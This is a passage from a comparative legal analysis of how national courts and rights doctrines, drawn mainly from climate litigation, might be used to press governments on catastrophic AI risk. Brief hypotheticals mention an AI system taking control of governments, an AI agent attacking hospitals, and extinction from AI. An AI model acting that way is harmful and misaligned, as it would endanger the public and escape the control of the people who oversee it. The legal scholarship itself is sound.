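Belgian judges have gone further than the District Court in The Hague. In November 2023 the Brussels Court of Appeal found that the federal government and two of the three regions had breached the rights to life and to private life, and ordered them to help cut Belgian emissions by at least 55% between 1990 and 2030. Avosetta's *Water Law & Sustainable Trajectories* explains how an association and 58,000 individuals obtained standing in a country that forbids suits on behalf of the general public. The court admitted the association under the Aarhus Convention. It admitted the individuals without requiring each to prove a personal effect, because scientists agreed that warming was dangerous for everyone. Claimants in an AI case could not use the Convention, which covers environmental matters, and would struggle to show that scientists agree to the same extent about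 the danger of AI.

Another obstacle is that some courts can only strike out parts of a law, so they can do very little about a danger that no law covers. In Austria, twelve children challenged the country's Climate Act because it had no targets after 2020. The Constitutional Court dismissed their application in 2023, partly because deleting the words they objected to would have changed what the Act required and made the judges into legislators.

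### Germany

In Germany, the most useful doctrine for litigants is the state's constitutional duty to protect life. The Federal Constitutional Court has recognised since 1975 that the state must protect life from private parties as well as refrain from taking it. The duty is not limited to environmental dangers, and the court applied it in its particle accelerator ruling to the fear that the experiments would destroy the Earth. Complainants must be personally affected, but the court accepted in *Neubauer* that a person can meet this requirement even if everyone else is affected too. It rejected the complaints of two environmental associations in that case, so an AI safety group would have to find individual complainants.

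The obstacle is that the court finds a breach only if the state has evidently failed, which the complainants in *Neubauer* could not show.

Claimants have occasionally met this standard. In December 2021 nine people with disabilities or serious illnesses persuaded the court that parliament had breached a duty to protect them. Hospitals feared running out of intensive care beds during the pandemic, and no law stopped doctors from putting disabled patients last. The judges told parliament to act without delay but let it choose the rules. The case shows that failing to legislate can breach the constitution, but the duty came from a clause that specifically forbids discrimination against disabled people, and experts had shown how the danger could arise in ordinary hospital decisions.

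Article 20a of the German constitution, which mattered greatly in *Neubauer*, is much less useful for AI. It requires the state to protect animals and the natural foundations of life, with future generations in mind. It might cover an engineered pathogen that spread through wildlife, but it would not cover an AI system that took control of governments without harming nature, although that might be worse for people.

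German law has also become slightly more open to claims from people abroad. Two Yemeni men complained that the United States used its air base at Ramstein, in Germany, to relay signals for drone strikes in their country. In July 2025 the Constitutional Court rejected their complaint but accepted that Germany can owe protection to foreigners abroad if there is a sufficient link to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic breaches of international law. Germany controls exports by Zeiss and Trumpf, which make the mirrors and lasers in ASML's most advanced machines, so someone abroad could argue that export licences provide the link. They would still have to show such a danger, and an accident at an AI developer would not normally be a systematic breach of international law.

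### The United Kingdom

Britain is the only country in the table where a leading developer has its headquarters. Under its Human Rights Act 1998, a public authority acts unlawfully if it breaches a Convention right, and a failure to act can count as a breach. But the Act expressly excludes a failure to introduce a bill in Parliament, so a claimant who argues that Britain needs a law on frontier AI cannot obtain an order for one.

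Judges can declare a statute incompatible with the Convention, but the statute remains in force and the government decides how to respond. This power is little help when the complaint is that no statute exists.

Under Britain's Human Rights Act, only those who meet the European Court of Human Rights' definition of a victim can sue, and British judges are reluctant to extend Convention rights further than that court has. In 2021 the High Court refused to let a climate charity, Plan B Earth, and several young people proceed with a human rights challenge to the government's climate policy.

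Ordinary judicial review is more promising in that campaign groups often have standing and judges can examine whether a minister followed the law and considered the right evidence. In May 2024 the High Court found the government's plan for meeting its carbon budgets unlawful, partly because the minister had wrongly assumed that every policy would deliver in full. That claim succeeded because the Climate Change Act 2008 sets legal duties to prepare such plans. Britain has no equivalent law for frontier AI, so a minister who ignores the danger breaches no such duty.

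A claimant could instead challenge a particular decision, such as awarding a government contract to a developer without assessing its safeguards. The court would ask whether the decision was rational and lawful, and officials could usually fix a defect by making the same decision again with better reasons.

The exclusion for failing to legislate does not bind the European Court of Human Rights, so a claimant who lost in Britain for that reason could complain there. Under the landfill ruling against Turkey, the absence of a suitable law can itself breach the Convention. Such a complaint may be the best available route to a ruling against a state that hosts a leading developer. It would take years, and the Conservative Party and Reform UK both want Britain to leave the Convention.

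### France

France has written the precautionary principle into its constitution. Under Article 5 of the Charter for the Environment, if serious and irreversible environmental damage is possible, public authorities must assess the risk and take provisional, proportionate measures, even if the science is uncertain. This duty counters the objection that the precautionary principle allows governments to act but doesn't require them to.

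The article covers only damage to the environment, although French judges have interpreted that generously. In 2013 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, considered a high-voltage power line that opponents feared would cause leukaemia in children. Studies had found a statistical association but had not proved causation. The judges held that the risk was plausible enough for the precautionary principle to apply, but approved the line because the authorities had taken reasonable measures. A claimant challenging AI development could use this ruling to show that the principle can apply without proof of causation. The claimant would still need to show a danger that reaches people through their surroundings, as an electromagnetic field does.

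French law also imposes a duty to protect outside environmental cases. In 2004 the Conseil d'État held the State liable for failing to protect workers from asbestos in private companies. It ruled that authorities responsible for workplace safety had to stay informed of the dangers and take suitable measures in light of current science. This is a good precedent for requiring a government to investigate AI risk, though the claims concerned people who were already ill.

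In an emergency, a French administrative judge can order measures within 48 hours to protect a fundamental freedom, including the right to life. The Conseil d'État used this procedure in 2013, after fatal shark attacks off the island of Réunion, to order the State to better inform swimmers and surfers of the danger. The procedure may be usable if an AI agent is attacking hospitals, but the danger must be specific and imminent.

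The main obstacle to a broader order is a 2023 ruling on identity checks. Amnesty International and other groups had shown that police discrimination was not confined to isolated cases, and they asked for wide-ranging reforms. The Conseil d'État held that an administrative judge may not take the place of the public authorities and redesign a public policy. The judge also cannot make the government introduce a bill. French judges have ordered stronger climate measures, but they did so to enforce targets that France had already adopted.

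### Colombia and the Inter-American Court

Chatham House expects rights-based climate cases to do well in countries such as Colombia, India and Pakistan whose courts have long enforced rights to housing, health and food. Judges there have experience of ordering governments to act and checking whether they have complied.

Colombia's 1991 constitution created the *tutela*, a simple action to protect fundamental rights. Anyone can bring one without a lawyer, and the judge must decide within ten days. Claimants can also bring a *tutela* against a private company if its conduct seriously and directly affects the collective interest, or if they are defenceless against it. Twenty-five young people used the procedure to challenge deforestation in the Amazon. In April 2018 the Supreme Court gave the government four months to prepare a plan against deforestation and five months to draw up an "intergenerational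 pact" for the forest.

Colombia's Constitutional Court addressed a limited question about AI in a 2024 *tutela* case. A judge had used ChatGPT while deciding a claim for an autistic child's medical care. The court upheld the judge's decision and told the body that runs the judiciary to issue guidance on AI.

Colombia's *tutela* is hard to use against AI development because it is a last resort for protecting an individual's own rights. Claimants must normally use another suitable action if one exists, unless they face imminent, irreparable harm. For a danger that threatens everyone, that action is the *acción popular*, which is probably the better choice for an AI claim. Anyone can bring one against the government or a company to prevent harm to a collective right. The statute's list of collective rights includes the prevention of technically foreseeable disasters, which fits an AI claim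 more closely than most laws do. The case would depend on whether extinction from AI is "technically foreseeable" or only conceivable.

Colombian judges can also draw on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. In 2025 the court issued an advisory opinion on climate change, which Chile and Colombia had requested. It recognised a right to a healthy climate and said that states must exercise enhanced due diligence, which includes assessing risks thoroughly, using the best available science and supervising companies. The judges also described, by four votes to three, the ban on conduct that could irreversibly damage the balance of the common ecosystem as one of the few international rules from which no state may depart (*jus cogens*).

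An AI claimant would argue that enhanced due diligence follows from the gravity of the harm, and that extinction is at least as grave and irreversible as climate change. A government would reply that the Inter-American Court relied on settled climate science and on the right to a healthy environment. This reply is strong on the *jus cogens* passage, which concerns ecosystems and barely won a majority. It is weaker on due diligence, because the court had required states to prevent private actors from violating the right to life long before it considered the climate.

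### India

In Indian public interest litigation, anyone acting in good faith can go to court on behalf of people whose rights are at stake, and judges have treated letters as petitions. The Supreme Court interprets the constitutional right to life broadly. In a March 2024 ruling about power lines that were killing the rare great Indian bustard, it recognised a right to be free from the adverse effects of climate change.

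Two older rulings by India's Supreme Court would be more useful against a technology company. After an oleum gas leak from a Delhi factory in 1985, the court held that a business engaged in a hazardous activity is absolutely liable for the harm it causes, however careful it was. In 1996, in a case about pollution from tanneries, it adopted the precautionary principle and required the industry to prove that its activity was environmentally harmless. If judges applied the 1996 rule to AI, a developer would have to prove that its models were safe. But that rule concerns the environment, and the liability rule applies only after harm has occurred.

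Indian judges are far more cautious about national technology policy. In 2013 the Supreme Court refused to stop a nuclear power station at Kudankulam, in Tamil Nadu, although residents feared a disaster like the one at Fukushima two years earlier. It held that nuclear power was a matter of national policy and that expert bodies had found the plant safe, but it issued fifteen safety directions. The court's refusal in August 2026 to hear the petition on government use of AI suggests similar caution. Judging by Kudankulam, an Indian AI claimant might win safeguards but not a halt to development. But unlike the nuclear claimants, an AI claimant could argue that no regulator had approved the technology as safe.

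### Pakistan

Asghar Leghari, a farmer, sued Pakistan's government in 2015 because it had done little to carry out its national climate policy. The Lahore High Court agreed that the delay violated fundamental rights, including the right to life. It made each ministry name an official responsible for climate measures and created a commission of officials, experts and campaigners to monitor progress. By January 2018 the government had carried out about two-thirds of the priority actions, and the judge replaced the commission with a smaller committee.

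*Leghari* helps a claimant whose government has made promises and ignored them, because the judge can enforce those promises instead of inventing a policy. Pakistan approved a national AI policy in July 2025, but it mainly covers skills, investment and the use of AI. Enforcing it would do little to reduce catastrophic risk and might speed up AI development.

An earlier Pakistani case, *Shehla Zia* (1994), is closer to the AI problem. Residents of Islamabad objected to an electricity substation near their homes because they feared its electromagnetic fields. The scientific evidence was inconclusive. The Supreme Court relied on the right to life and the precautionary principle, and appointed a firm of engineers to examine the plan before the authorities went ahead. A claimant could ask for a similar independent study of an AI system. However, *Shehla Zia* concerned a specific local project,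 and no frontier developer has a comparable project in Pakistan.

Recent changes to Pakistan's constitution have also weakened the judges these cases depend on. In November 2025 an amendment moved constitutional cases from the Supreme Court to a new court. Mansoor Ali Shah, who had decided *Leghari* before joining the Supreme Court, resigned in protest.

### South Korea

On 29 August 2024, South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled unanimously for young people who had challenged the country's climate law. The law set a goal of carbon neutrality by 2050 and required a 40% cut in emissions by 2030, but it included no reduction targets for 2031 to 2049. The judges held that, without those targets, the law did not give people the minimum protection the constitution requires and would shift an excessive burden to the future. They gave the legislature until 28 February 2026 to amend the law, and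 did not strike down the 2030 target.

Article 34 of the constitution suits an AI claim better than the environmental right behind that ruling, because it requires the state to endeavour to prevent disasters and protect citizens from them, without limiting the kind of disaster.

South Korea also has a law for claimants to challenge, which matters because Korean judges accept complaints about an incomplete law much more readily than complaints that no law exists. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with computation above a threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act exempts AI used solely for defence or national security.

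A claimant could argue that the fines in Korea's AI Basic Act are too small to deter a company that spends billions on training, and that the Act sets no limit on the danger a model may pose. The first argument is straightforward, because a judge can compare the fines with the company's spending. The second is weaker than its counterpart in the climate case. Korea's climate law set a goal of carbon neutrality by 2050, so the judges could see that it lacked emissions targets for nineteen of the years before then, but the AI Basic Act sets no comparable goal against which a court could identify a gap.

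The obstacle is the minimum-protection test, which resembles the German standard. A country with one of the world's first general laws on AI can plausibly claim to have done more than the minimum.

### Whether receptive courts lack power over developers

The courts that have been boldest on climate change are mostly in countries that do not host frontier developers. Colombia and Pakistan have the most flexible procedures in the table but almost no control over the companies. The United States and China host the most developers, but American federal courts recognise no general duty to protect, and Chinese courts do not hear claims that a law or policy violates the constitution. Britain hosts one leading developer, and its judges cannot require legislation.

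The pattern is based on only a few countries, and there is no evidence that hosting AI companies made courts cautious. The American rules are much older than the AI industry. Colombia adopted its present constitution in 1991 and South Korea in 1987, when new bills of rights commonly included duties on the state to act. Also, the countries that look receptive do so because of how they have treated environmental claims. The Indian Supreme Court, for example, has not been as bold about AI.

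Three supplier countries are exceptions. The Netherlands has generous rules on collective actions and controls ASML's exports. South Korea has a court willing to find gaps in legislation, and its companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Germany controls essential parts of ASML's machines, although its judges are more deferential.

India is a different kind of partial exception because its courts could order the government to keep unsafe models out of one of the world's largest markets. Developers would then lose many users. They might add safeguards to keep those users, but they could also withdraw the product from India and continue training elsewhere.

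A supplier's government can affect development itself, not only sales. But a Korean order making memory exports conditional on safety rules would have the same main weakness as the hypothetical Dutch claim over ASML, because developers would keep the chips they already had. The Korean government also has less control over this memory than the Dutch government has over lithography, because the American company Micron makes it too.
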